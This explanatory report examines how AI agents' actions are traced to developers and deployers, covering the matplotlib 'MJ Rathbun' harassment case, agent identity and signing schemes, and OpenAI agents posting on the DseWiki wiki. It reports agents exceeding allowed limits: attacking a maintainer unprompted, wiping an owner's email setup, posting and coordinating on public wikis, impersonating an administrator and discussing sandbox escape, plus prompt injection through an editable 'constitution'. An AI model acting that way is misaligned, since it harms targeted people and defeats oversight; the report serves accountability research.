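# Attributing an AI agent's actions to its developer or deployer

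## The parties behind an agent and the questions attribution must answer

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a control loop that let it act over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents send email, edit code, browse websites and run commands, usually through ordinary accounts that don't show who built or runs the agent. Attribution means establishing that a given party's system took a given action. Computer crime investigators have faced much the same task with human intruders for decades. Agents make it harder because several companies may have supplied parts of the same agent, and because the action may be one that nobody asked for.

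### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent whose owner was unknown published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. According to his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub. Matplotlib's maintainers want a human in the loop for new contributions, and the account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent looked up his past work and, on 11 February, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

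Outsiders learned the rest gradually. By 12 February Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, had recognised the framework as OpenClaw because the code was plainly machine-written and the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, in the style of OpenClaw and its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of such agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), explains that OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a model the user chooses to messaging channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. Recognising the framework therefore did not identify the model, nor did it identify the person behind the agent.

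Days later, the agent was still submitting code and nobody had claimed it. Shambaugh asked whoever ran it to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the accounts without revealing their name. About six days after the attack, the person behind MJ Rathbun came forward but stayed anonymous.

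That person told Shambaugh that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They had told it to set itself scheduled reminders for almost everything, and when it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. They also shared the agent's "soul document", a plain text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The document opened by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down.

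The model was never publicly identified. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 1373*, lists an "Unknown large language model" and an unknown deployer.

### Who the parties are

Six kinds of party can have a hand in what an agent does.

| Party | Role | In the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model the agent runs on | Several, none identified |
| Host | Serves the model over a network and keeps records of its use | Several, none identified |
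| Deployer | Configures and runs the agent | One anonymous person |
| User | Gives the agent tasks or messages while it runs | Mainly the deployer, in very short messages |
| Tool provider | Supplies the framework, or the services through which the agent acts | OpenClaw, GitHub |
| Outside evaluator | Tests a model or agent that someone else built | None known |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI was the developer, host and deployer because the agents came from its own evaluation. Shapira's team put Anthropic's Claude Opus and the openly downloadable Kimi K2.5 into OpenClaw, gave the agents email and command-line access, and had twenty researchers try to break them. In that study, the evaluators were also the deployers and users.

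Roles that one company usually fills can also be split between several. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points to services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which host models that other companies trained. OpenClaw works equally well with a model on the deployer's own computer, as UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* notes. An agent run this way has no outside host, so no outside company holds any record of the model's use.

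Researchers have not settled on names for these parties. Chocron and colleagues call the deployer the "operator" and the host the "vendor", while Shapira and colleagues call the deployer the "owner" and use "provider" for both developer and host. Loose naming can be misleading. For example, the AI Incident Database lists OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the developers of MJ Rathbun, although OpenClaw supplied only the framework and Moltbook only a place to post. The entry omits whichever companies trained the models.

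### Five separate questions

"Whose agent was it?" runs together at least five questions:

1. Was the actor an AI agent at all?
2. Which model was it running on?
3. Which account, and which deployer, stood behind it?
4. Did anyone intend the act?
5. How much did each party contribute?

Shambaugh has good evidence that there was an agent. He pulled the account's GitHub history and found activity at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into that 59-hour stretch. Posts of around a thousand words appeared faster than a person could have researched and typed them, and they contained invented facts. The deployer's own post had spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests a different author using a word processor. Still, people do pose as bots. Shambaugh cites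 an early study from Tsinghua University that attributed 54% of activity on Moltbook to humans doing this, though he is unsure whether that figure counts people who merely prompted an agent. He estimates a 5% chance that no agent existed.

None of this narrows down which model was involved. The deployer's confession arguably made that question harder, since an agent that rotates between models may use a different one for each call. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble drawing on several models. Someone would have to establish which model drafted this post, and nobody has published that.

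The confession only partly answers the question of who deployed the agent. The person who admitted to running it could upload to its blog, but that access shows only control of an account, and a complaint or lawsuit has to be brought against a person. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it with the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. "Thick" identity, which is harder to establish, distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. Thin identity is still unresolved in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh says he found clues to the deployer's location and demographic but chose not to share them, to avoid a witch hunt.

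Finding the deployer also did not settle whether anyone intended the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, and a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved it. Even if the agent acted without instruction or approval, it is unclear who wrote the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" in its soul document. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file as it learns, and the deployer claims not to know when those lines were added. If the deployer wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless set-up, but if the agent added them over time, the deployer's fault lies more in a lack of oversight.

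Even if the deployer's story is true in every detail, it doesn't settle how responsibility should be divided. The deployer told the agent to handle disputes alone and kept it running for six days after the attack. OpenClaw ships with a personality file that the agent can rewrite. Some developer trained a model that produced a character attack in response to instructions the blog post *Tech Things* calls "very tame", and Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shapira and colleagues met the same problem when one of their agents wiped out its owner's email set-up at someone else's request. They list the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the framework and the provider of the model as candidates for blame, but don't choose among them.

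Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little, because personal harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace whether or not a human gives the order. That seems right as a warning to the public, but the scenario does matter for responsibility, because a deployer who ordered the post did something different from one who failed to supervise the agent. The developer's part also looks different in each case.

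### What the affected party sees and what the host sees

Agents use the same networks and accounts as people and leave the same kinds of trace, so they are not inherently more anonymous. Chocron and colleagues argue that attribution is difficult because no single party holds enough of the evidence. The affected party sees the action, including the post, the source account and the network traffic, but not the model calls behind it or the account that paid for them. The host logs each call's input, output, time, session (one connected run of calls) and account (the customer record it charges). It does not see what the agent then did in the world, which tools it used, or what the deployer's software did to a text before passing it on. Chocron and colleagues call this split in the evidence the observability gap.

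In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh had the blog posts and the full GitHub history. A host whose model drafted the attack would have had the draft logged under an account, but no particular reason to look for it. Because the deployer rotated between providers, even a cooperative host would probably have held only fragments of the record. The best evidence of intent was the edit history of the soul document. OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory and instructions as text files on the owner's disk, so that history was held by the deployer, who had the most to lose from it. Shambaugh asked for the history but got the file as the deployer chose to present it.

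The OpenClaw framework ran locally, but the deployer described using several providers, none of which had the full picture. This implies that the model calls went to companies with customer records. *Tech Things* therefore overstates its bleaker conclusion that OpenClaw leaves no point of leverage because everything runs on local hardware. That conclusion is true of agents whose models also run locally.

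Investigators face a similar split with human intruders, and they usually resolve it by piecing together platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident. They worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them. In their example, a misconfigured price-checking agent floods another company's service with requests. There is no real crime and nobody is hiding, but the affected company sees only the traffic and doesn't know whom to contact.

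### How evidence shifts belief

With the evidence scattered like this, attribution seldom ends in proof. Investigators compare rival explanations and ask how well each fits what they have found. Bayes' rule does this in numbers. The *prior* is the probability an investigator gives an explanation before seeing a piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence turning up if the explanation were true. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards. For an explanation H and evidence E:

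P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Each explanation's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the explanations so that the posteriors add up to 100%. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

Shambaugh gives his odds without the working behind them, so the numbers in this example are made up to show the mechanism.

| | Agent acted alone | Deployer directed it | No agent |
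|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Likelihood of 59 hours of steady activity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Posterior | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Likelihood of an apology and no further attacks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Posterior | 74% | 25% | 1% |

The steady activity all but rules out a human at the keyboard, who would have to sleep. It doesn't distinguish between an agent under orders and an agent left alone, because both would keep the same hours, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1. The apology does distinguish between them if, as Shambaugh assumes, somebody stirring up trouble for fun would have carried on.

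Some of the evidence he lists for the agent acting alone looks weaker by this test. The deployer denies ordering the attack, but a deployer who had ordered it would very likely deny it too. The soul document the deployer shared matches the one the agent posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the deployer could post to the agent's blog, so a match is nearly as probable if the document is a fabrication. Several of his clues also overlap. The long dashes, bold type and tidy headings in the agent's posts are all signs that a model wrote the text, so an investigator who multiplies them together as if they were independent will be far too confident.

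The prior also needs evidence, and the available evidence is mixed. Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and repeatedly asked their owners for instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. Taken alone, these findings make it more likely that the deployer gave the order. But they also report that self-directed work did not appear without explicit instructions to set it up, and MJ Rathbun's deployer claims to have given such instructions.

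Shambaugh's probabilities for his three explanations add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a fourth, that a third party steered the agent through text it read online. No later evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, and this explanation probably deserves slightly more than zero. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could keep editing, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

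## Identity attached to the agent in advance

Shambaugh had to guess who owned MJ Rathbun because its accounts were not linked to any verified person. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose creating that link before an agent acts by combining identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding means checking who a legal person is and linking that person to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to number plates and vehicle registries. The comparison works well because a witness can write down a plate without learning the driver's name. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can reach. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, which has its own history, memory and tools.

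| | What it records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | The link between an agent, or its actions, and a person or company | Possibly only authorised parties, for example in a legal case. Others may learn just that a real person is responsible |
| Certificate | Claims by a user, deployer or auditor about the agent's tools, abilities, level of autonomy or handling of sensitive data | Anyone dealing with the agent |
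| Agent ID | The identifier of one running copy, plus any certificates or bound identity attached to it | Anyone dealing with the agent. Chan and colleagues leave open when it should lead to the user |

Existing identifiers provide some of the information needed to attribute an agent's actions. Software often accesses an online service on a user's behalf with a token issued under a standard called OAuth, which identifies the user's account to that service. But the token cannot connect an agent's activity across services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses are no better, since they change and several users can share one. An agent ID could fill these gaps if the sites an agent visits recognise it.

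The reliability of a certificate depends on who issues it. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking the policies it claimed to verify. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from displaying it.

### One request through a signed chain

Suppose the retailer that deployed Chocron and colleagues' runaway price-checking agent has set up every available form of identification. Each form relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key produced a given signature and that the signed text hasn't changed since.

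1. The retailer starts the agent on its own servers. A workload identity system, such as one built on the SPIFFE standard, checks the running process and signs a short-lived certificate for it. The system logs which process received which certificate.
2. An employee authorises the agent to look up prices. The retailer's authorisation server checks the employee's login and the agent's certificate, then signs an OAuth token. The token names the employee as the person the agent acts for, names the agent in an "act" (actor) field, and sets permissions and an expiry time. The server logs the grant.
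3. The agent starts a sub-agent to deal with one supplier, and trades its own token for a narrower one. The server checks that the new permissions don't exceed the old ones, signs a token naming the sub-agent as the actor and the agent as the party that delegated to it, and logs the exchange.
4. The sub-agent requests a page from the supplier's website and signs parts of the request, such as the destination and the time. The website fetches the public key that the retailer has published, checks the signature and the time, and stores the request with the key's identifier.

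When the sub-agent gets stuck in a loop, the supplier can look up the key in its log and identify the retailer. The retailer can then use its own records to trace the sub-agent to the agent and then to the employee. The supplier never learns the employee's name. The supplier could check the token only if it had agreed in advance to accept tokens from the retailer's server, and a public website usually has no such agreement with the companies whose agents visit it.

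Existing standards cover most of this chain, but the handover to the sub-agent is a weak point. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents on the market come close to this set-up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published both a stable user-agent string (the name a program gives to websites) and the IP addresses the agent uses, so a site can check one against the other. Six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's.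 Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

The researchers drew these counts from public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves without anyone having documented it. But the vendor DataDome similarly estimates in *AI agent identity crisis* that 80% of AI agents rely on labels that anyone can fake.

Willison logged a visit from ChatGPT Agent and found that it carried a signature but was labeled as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. A site that didn't know to look for the signature would probably have counted the visit as a person's. The signature also identifies only OpenAI's product, so a site with a complaint would have to ask OpenAI which user gave the agent the task.

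Some developers have chosen to let their agents pass as human visitors. Browser Use, one of the indexed agents, advertises browsing "like a human" and getting past anti-bot systems. Perplexity argues that its assistant works just as a human assistant would and so need not obey websites' instructions for bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, did not identify itself as an agent. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives its developer a reason not to identify it. Chan and colleagues suggest changing that incentive by offering agents a separate channel with looser rate limits than human visitors get. Sites could then require an ID on that channel.

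Inside companies, the main obstacle is habit. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a service. Yet they rate SPIFFE as ready for production. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has spread much further, and 20 of the 30 indexed agents support it. It now supports OAuth, but its designers left identity out of scope.

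The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on these gaps. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A related NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked, among other things, what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should outlast a single task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

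NIST then published ten principles in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for every agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and an activity log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all of them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), in the programme for a November conference, still described NIST's demonstration project as planned. The initiative has therefore produced questions and principles so far, but no finished guide for companies to follow.

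### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed the text, and that the text hasn't changed since. Any further conclusion about who acted depends on how well the owner protected the key.

The obvious problem is that an agent's key can be stolen. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief can run a different program, sign its output with the agent's key, and pass every check. For attribution, this can be worse than having no signature, because seemingly strong evidence identifies the wrong deployer. Short-lived credentials reduce the risk, as does DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key kept by the token's rightful holder, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

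Shared accounts cause a similar problem even when no crime is involved. If a company runs ten agents on one key, a signature is equally likely whichever agent acted, so it doesn't help identify which of the ten did. Sub-agents can recreate this problem even in a carefully designed system. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity system for agents in China in which sub-agents that share their parent's connection software also share its key. They accept that the evidence can then identify the group but not the sub-agent responsible.

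A signature is also weak evidence of intent. An employee can properly authorise an agent that then follows instructions hidden in a web page, using valid credentials throughout. Asking a person to approve each action does not fully solve this, because an approval given by reflex is weak evidence that the person wanted what followed. NIST warned in August that people who face constant approval requests start to accept them without reading, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report.

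Finally, an agent may carry no credential. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, would have had no reason to register. GitHub could have required agents to register, but it would then have needed a reliable way to tell agents from people, and Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles usually used for this, tend to be unreliable. Tracing unregistered agents requires other methods, such as canaries, which are pieces of distinctive text that a site plants for an agent to read and the agent's host to search for.

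### Tying identity to the program

Lin and colleagues address stolen keys by making the agent's program its identity. In their system, Binding Agent ID, the owner registers a short code computed from the program, so changing the program changes the code. A blockchain stores the registration and links it to the owner, whose identity an approved institution has verified. The agent must then produce zero-knowledge proofs, which give mathematical evidence that a computation ran as claimed without revealing its private data. These show that the owner passed a biometric check, that the agent's configuration matches the registered version, and that each turn of the task ran on the registered program. Every proof after the first also verifies the ones before it, so nobody can reorder or drop a step without detection. A thief who has the key but runs a different program can't produce a valid proof.

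Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured it on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's biometric check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Task, turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Task, turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
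| Task, turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

In total, the computer took about 2 minutes 42 seconds to prove 73 milliseconds of work. The receiving website checks each proof in under a tenth of a second. Registering an agent also uses about 508,000 units of "gas", the unit by which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation, and each later update uses about 129,000.

Delays of this length might be acceptable for a large payment, but not for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps. The proofs also almost certainly covered only the software around the model and not the model's own computation, because no large language model could produce a response in 19 milliseconds on that computer. A deployer could then switch models without changing the program, as MJ Rathbun's owner did. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPIFFE has the same gap,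 because it identifies the machine or process and not the model running on it. The paper proposes adding a code computed from the model and checking the agent's behaviour over time. But computing the code requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and the developers of most leading models keep those private.

Self-editing agents would also fit badly into a system like this. If OpenClaw's editable personality file counted as part of the registered configuration, each edit would either fail the check or require another paid update. Lin and colleagues also claim that checking the owner's biometrics stops outsiders from injecting commands. A biometric check may stop a stranger from starting the agent, but it doesn't stop a web page the agent reads later from injecting commands.

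### The privacy objection and hidden owners

All of these schemes create records that connect people to their agents, and Chan and colleagues list the main dangers of such records. Thieves could steal the identity data, and harassers could use it to expose people. Would-be whistleblowers might stay silent, and people might hesitate to express unusual ideas. Attackers could also use an ID that many services log to learn which agents are worth hijacking and which websites to plant instructions on.

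Proponents of linking an identity to an agent mainly reply that the identity need not be published. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a good reason to ask, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. Shambaugh's decision to withhold his clues about the deployer supports keeping names private. Proponents also accept that linking identities won't suit every use of agents.

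The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe goes further and splits the intermediary's role between two bodies. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which passes a reference number, without the name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency. The Center links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers. Neither body alone can link an agent to a person. The agent receives a credential confirming that some verified person stands behind it. It presents fresh proof of this on each call to a service that requires it, and the service keeps the proof. To find the owner, a legal authority has to make the Center disclose the number and then make the Ministry match it to a name.

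The Chinese system hides from the public even the fact that two agents share an owner, but it offers no evidence of what program an agent was running. Binding Agent ID supplies that evidence but makes the links between owners and agents public, so anyone can see which agents belong to the same unnamed owner.

He and colleagues acknowledge the biggest weakness of the Chinese system, which is that both halves belong to one state, so no technical barrier stops the government from identifying anyone. They argue that having to compel two agencies at least leaves a record. Even without a person's name, the Center can link all of that person's agents to one another. The name found by a search may also belong to a stand-in who registered the agent for somebody else. Their paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements. Three of its four authors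 work for organisations with a role in the system.

He and colleagues compare their design with two alternatives. Europe's digital identity wallets let users choose what to reveal, which protects them from the state but allows a wrongdoer to reveal nothing. Threshold cryptography makes unmasking mathematically impossible unless a set number of independent parties cooperate. The researchers concede that this resists abuse better than their own design, though it is harder to run, and they expect that a state would appoint the parties anyway. They suggest choosing between these designs according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They advise against systems like theirs where courts can't restrain the authority that does the unmasking. Their reply to the privacy objection is convincing about companies and strangers, but it leaves the danger from government largely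 unanswered because they don't say whether China's courts can restrain that authority.

Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under current law, which may also reassure some critics. But He and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to register grows as more services require a credential, so this protection would weaken as the system became more useful.

Court orders are better suited to serious fraud than to minor problems such as a price-checking agent stuck in a loop. A supplier affected by the loop doesn't need the deployer's name, only a way to get the agent stopped. Chan and colleagues leave open whether anyone who has an agent's ID should be able to contact the agent. Messages sent directly to the agent would give attackers another way to plant instructions, so it would be safer to forward them to the deployer without revealing who that is. Shambaugh similarly offered MJ Rathbun's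 owner anonymity.

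## Inferring the source from public traces

An agent without a credential still leaves posts, usernames and network addresses on the sites it uses. In September 2026, four researchers used such traces to attribute thousands of posts on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, to agents run by OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. DseWiki is therefore one of the few cases where anyone can compare an outside attribution with the confirmed source.

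### The posts on DseWiki

DseWiki is about 25 years old, and before the agents arrived people had edited it about 20 times in a decade. The researchers were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. According to a Reuters story carried in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They thought AI agents had written the posts because these appeared at superhuman speed, dealt almost entirely with technical questions, and came from users who called themselves and each other agents.

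Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents tried some test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleared the pages as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with around 13,000 edits over the next week, and stopped on 22 June. A final burst followed on 1 and 2 July.

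The agents seem to have been working through a timed research exercise, usually with five rounds of questions about obscure statistics. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question and about a minute for a follow-up. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers believe the agents were supposed to read the web but not post to it. They could not tell whether the exercise was part of training or testing. They could see only what the agents wrote on public pages, and not the agents' written reasoning, which is in OpenAI's records and would show much more about their motives.

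At least three explanations fit a wiki full of posts signed with OpenAI's name. OpenAI could have run the agents itself, which would make it the developer, host and deployer. A customer could have run them on OpenAI's models. Or an imitator could have used another company's model, or a simple script, and signed the posts to make OpenAI look responsible.

### Edits, posts and names

The published totals differ but are compatible. NDTV and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, both give more than 15,000 edits, which is a loose lower bound for DseWiki. The researchers' analysis of network addresses covers about 17,000 edits on DseWiki. Their headline figure of about 18,000 posts probably includes posts on other wikis that the same agents used.

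These totals are all likely too low. DseWiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, and another affected wiki keeps those longer than 100, so some short edits on deleted pages are permanently lost. Some edits were also lists of links, backup copies of pages that the moderator was deleting, or pieces of a dataset too large for one page, rather than messages.

The number of agents is harder to establish. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 distinct self-given names, with an average of fewer than five edits per name. But an agent could post under several names, and two agents could pick the same one, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700.

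### What the names and addresses show

About half of the users had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names are the most striking clues in the case and the easiest to fake, since posters on an open wiki choose their own usernames. Someone trying to implicate OpenAI would have picked names like these, and a customer's agent might well name itself after the company that made its model.

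The dates in the names are a little more informative. Whoever set up the exercise had apparently told each agent it was running on a different random date, and the agents used these dates to tell themselves apart. "Mar26" therefore doesn't mean the agent was active in March. A hoaxer could have invented this detail, but would have had little reason to.

Network addresses are harder to fake, because a website has to send its reply to the address that made the request. The researchers found that 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI trains and runs models on Azure, and the researchers describe it as the leading AI company most reliant on that service. But anyone with a payment card can rent a server there. The Azure addresses therefore make a prankster working from home a less likely source, but they do little to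 rule out a customer or a well-prepared imitator.

Requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool are better evidence. OpenAI's models can open web pages through this tool, and OpenAI publishes the IP addresses it uses. The researchers found that the tool usually requested a wiki page within several minutes of an Azure address editing it. In June, they counted 380,901 requests from the tool, an average of nearly nine a minute. Some could have come from ordinary ChatGPT users, but there can't have been many people asking about a wiki that hardly anybody had edited for ten years.

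An imitator could not send requests directly from OpenAI's addresses. They could ask ChatGPT to open the pages, but they would have had to do this hundreds of thousands of times, minutes after each set of edits, without knowing whether anyone would check the logs. The requests therefore make it very likely that the agents were using an OpenAI model. They are much weaker evidence of who was running the agents, because the tool also fetches pages for OpenAI's customers.

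### Telling OpenAI from its customers

The case against a customer rests mainly on what the agents were doing and how many of them were doing it. The researchers gave four reasons for thinking that OpenAI had deployed the agents itself:

- Running agents under thousands of names for six weeks would be expensive and unusual for anyone outside an AI company.
- The timed questions looked like an artificial exercise for training or testing a model, and the researchers could not find it among published tests.
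- Some agents tried to tamper with the wiki or pose as its administrator. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts.
- Customers can run OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on machines that OpenAI provides, but they have no way to start those machines automatically in large numbers.

The last point is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers acknowledge, a customer could have rented its own Azure machines and connected them to OpenAI's models. The point about safeguards depends on how often they fail, which outsiders don't know. The exercise is the strongest of the four points, because a business that wants statistics on cancer in Iowa has no reason to give its agents only 65 seconds to find them or to tell each agent a different date.

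But organisations other than OpenAI might also build such an exercise. A contractor preparing training material, or an outside evaluator testing OpenAI's models, might have private questions, artificial time limits and plenty of money. Either would count as a customer here, because it would have configured and run the agents. The scale and the exercise are much stronger evidence against an ordinary customer than against a contractor or evaluator like this.

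### The staff visits and the sudden stop

On 21 June, the wiki began to receive visits from addresses that the researchers connected to OpenAI's staff. Thirteen fell within blocks that a public registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and that the researchers associate with the company's San Francisco headquarters. The researchers attributed another 42 to employees because the visitors behaved much like those from the first 13, which makes these 42 weaker evidence.

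The researchers also describe the visitors' browsing as human-like, but Columbia Journalism Review notes that an AI browser such as OpenAI's Atlas can look the same in a site's logs. The registry entry makes the 13 addresses persuasive because an outsider would need access to OpenAI's network to browse from one of them, whether the visitor was a person or a program.

The visits show that somebody at OpenAI probably knew about the wiki by 21 June, more than two months before the researchers published anything. The visits alone do not show whose agents were there, because OpenAI might equally have been investigating a customer that was breaking its rules, or strangers using its name. Still, it is hard to see how the company would have learned of an imitator on such an obscure site, whereas its own records could have led it to agents using its models.

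The agents stopped on 22 June, the day after the first visits, having posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found them and shut them down. But the exercise might also have ended, or the moderator might have found a way to keep the agents out. The wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, so an imitator could have seen the visits and decided to quit.

Later evidence makes some of these explanations less likely. In September, the research lab Transluce found similar activity on an unrelated service and reported that it collapsed on the same day as the activity on DseWiki. DseWiki's moderator couldn't have caused that, so the agents were probably stopped by something that happened where they were running. But OpenAI could have either stopped its own agents or cut off a customer, and an exercise that had finished would also end everywhere at once.

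Willison notes that the burst of edits on 1 and 2 July was on a different topic, which may mean that OpenAI stopped one exercise and another group of agents later found the same wiki. Either way, whatever happened on 22 June did not permanently close off the wiki.

### Putting the evidence together

The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the clues combine. The starting probabilities are 30% that OpenAI ran the agents, 50% that a customer did and 20% that an imitator did. Each row gives the likelihood of a piece of evidence under each explanation, then the updated probabilities in the same order.

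| Evidence | OpenAI | Customer | Imitator | Updated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names suggesting OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31%, 31%, 38% |
| Azure addresses | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51%, 26%, 23% |
| Requests from ChatGPT's fetching tool | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 71%, 27%, 2% |
| Large private exercise with time limits | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 93%, 7%, under 1% |
| Staff visits, then a sudden stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 98%, 2%, under 0.1% |

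With these numbers, the names make an imitator more likely. The fetching tool then almost rules one out. Of all the rows, the exercise best distinguishes OpenAI from a customer.

The visits and the stop share a row because they are not independent. If OpenAI discovered its agents on the wiki, staff would visit it, and somebody would then shut the agents down. Counting the two events separately would count that discovery twice. The names are not independent either. Agents built on one model and given similar instructions will tend to choose similar names, so 1,800 of them add little to the first few. On the figures in the table, the names together multiply the odds that the source is OpenAI rather than a customer by about 1.7. Treating just ten names as separate clues would multiply those odds by about 165.

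The result also depends on the kind of customer. For a contractor that builds tests for OpenAI, the private exercise might be just as likely as for OpenAI itself. Raising that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the probability that OpenAI was the deployer from 98% to 91%. If staff would also have been just as likely to visit the wiki and stop a contractor's agents, the probability falls to 73%. The public traces were strong evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, but considerably weaker evidence that OpenAI was the deployer.

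### OpenAI's reply and confirmation

Reporting by Reuters removed some of the remaining doubt on 4 September, the day of publication. Two people inside OpenAI who were familiar with the matter said that company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the intrusion into Hugging Face. This evidence does not depend on the wiki's logs, so it adds more than many further posts would have.

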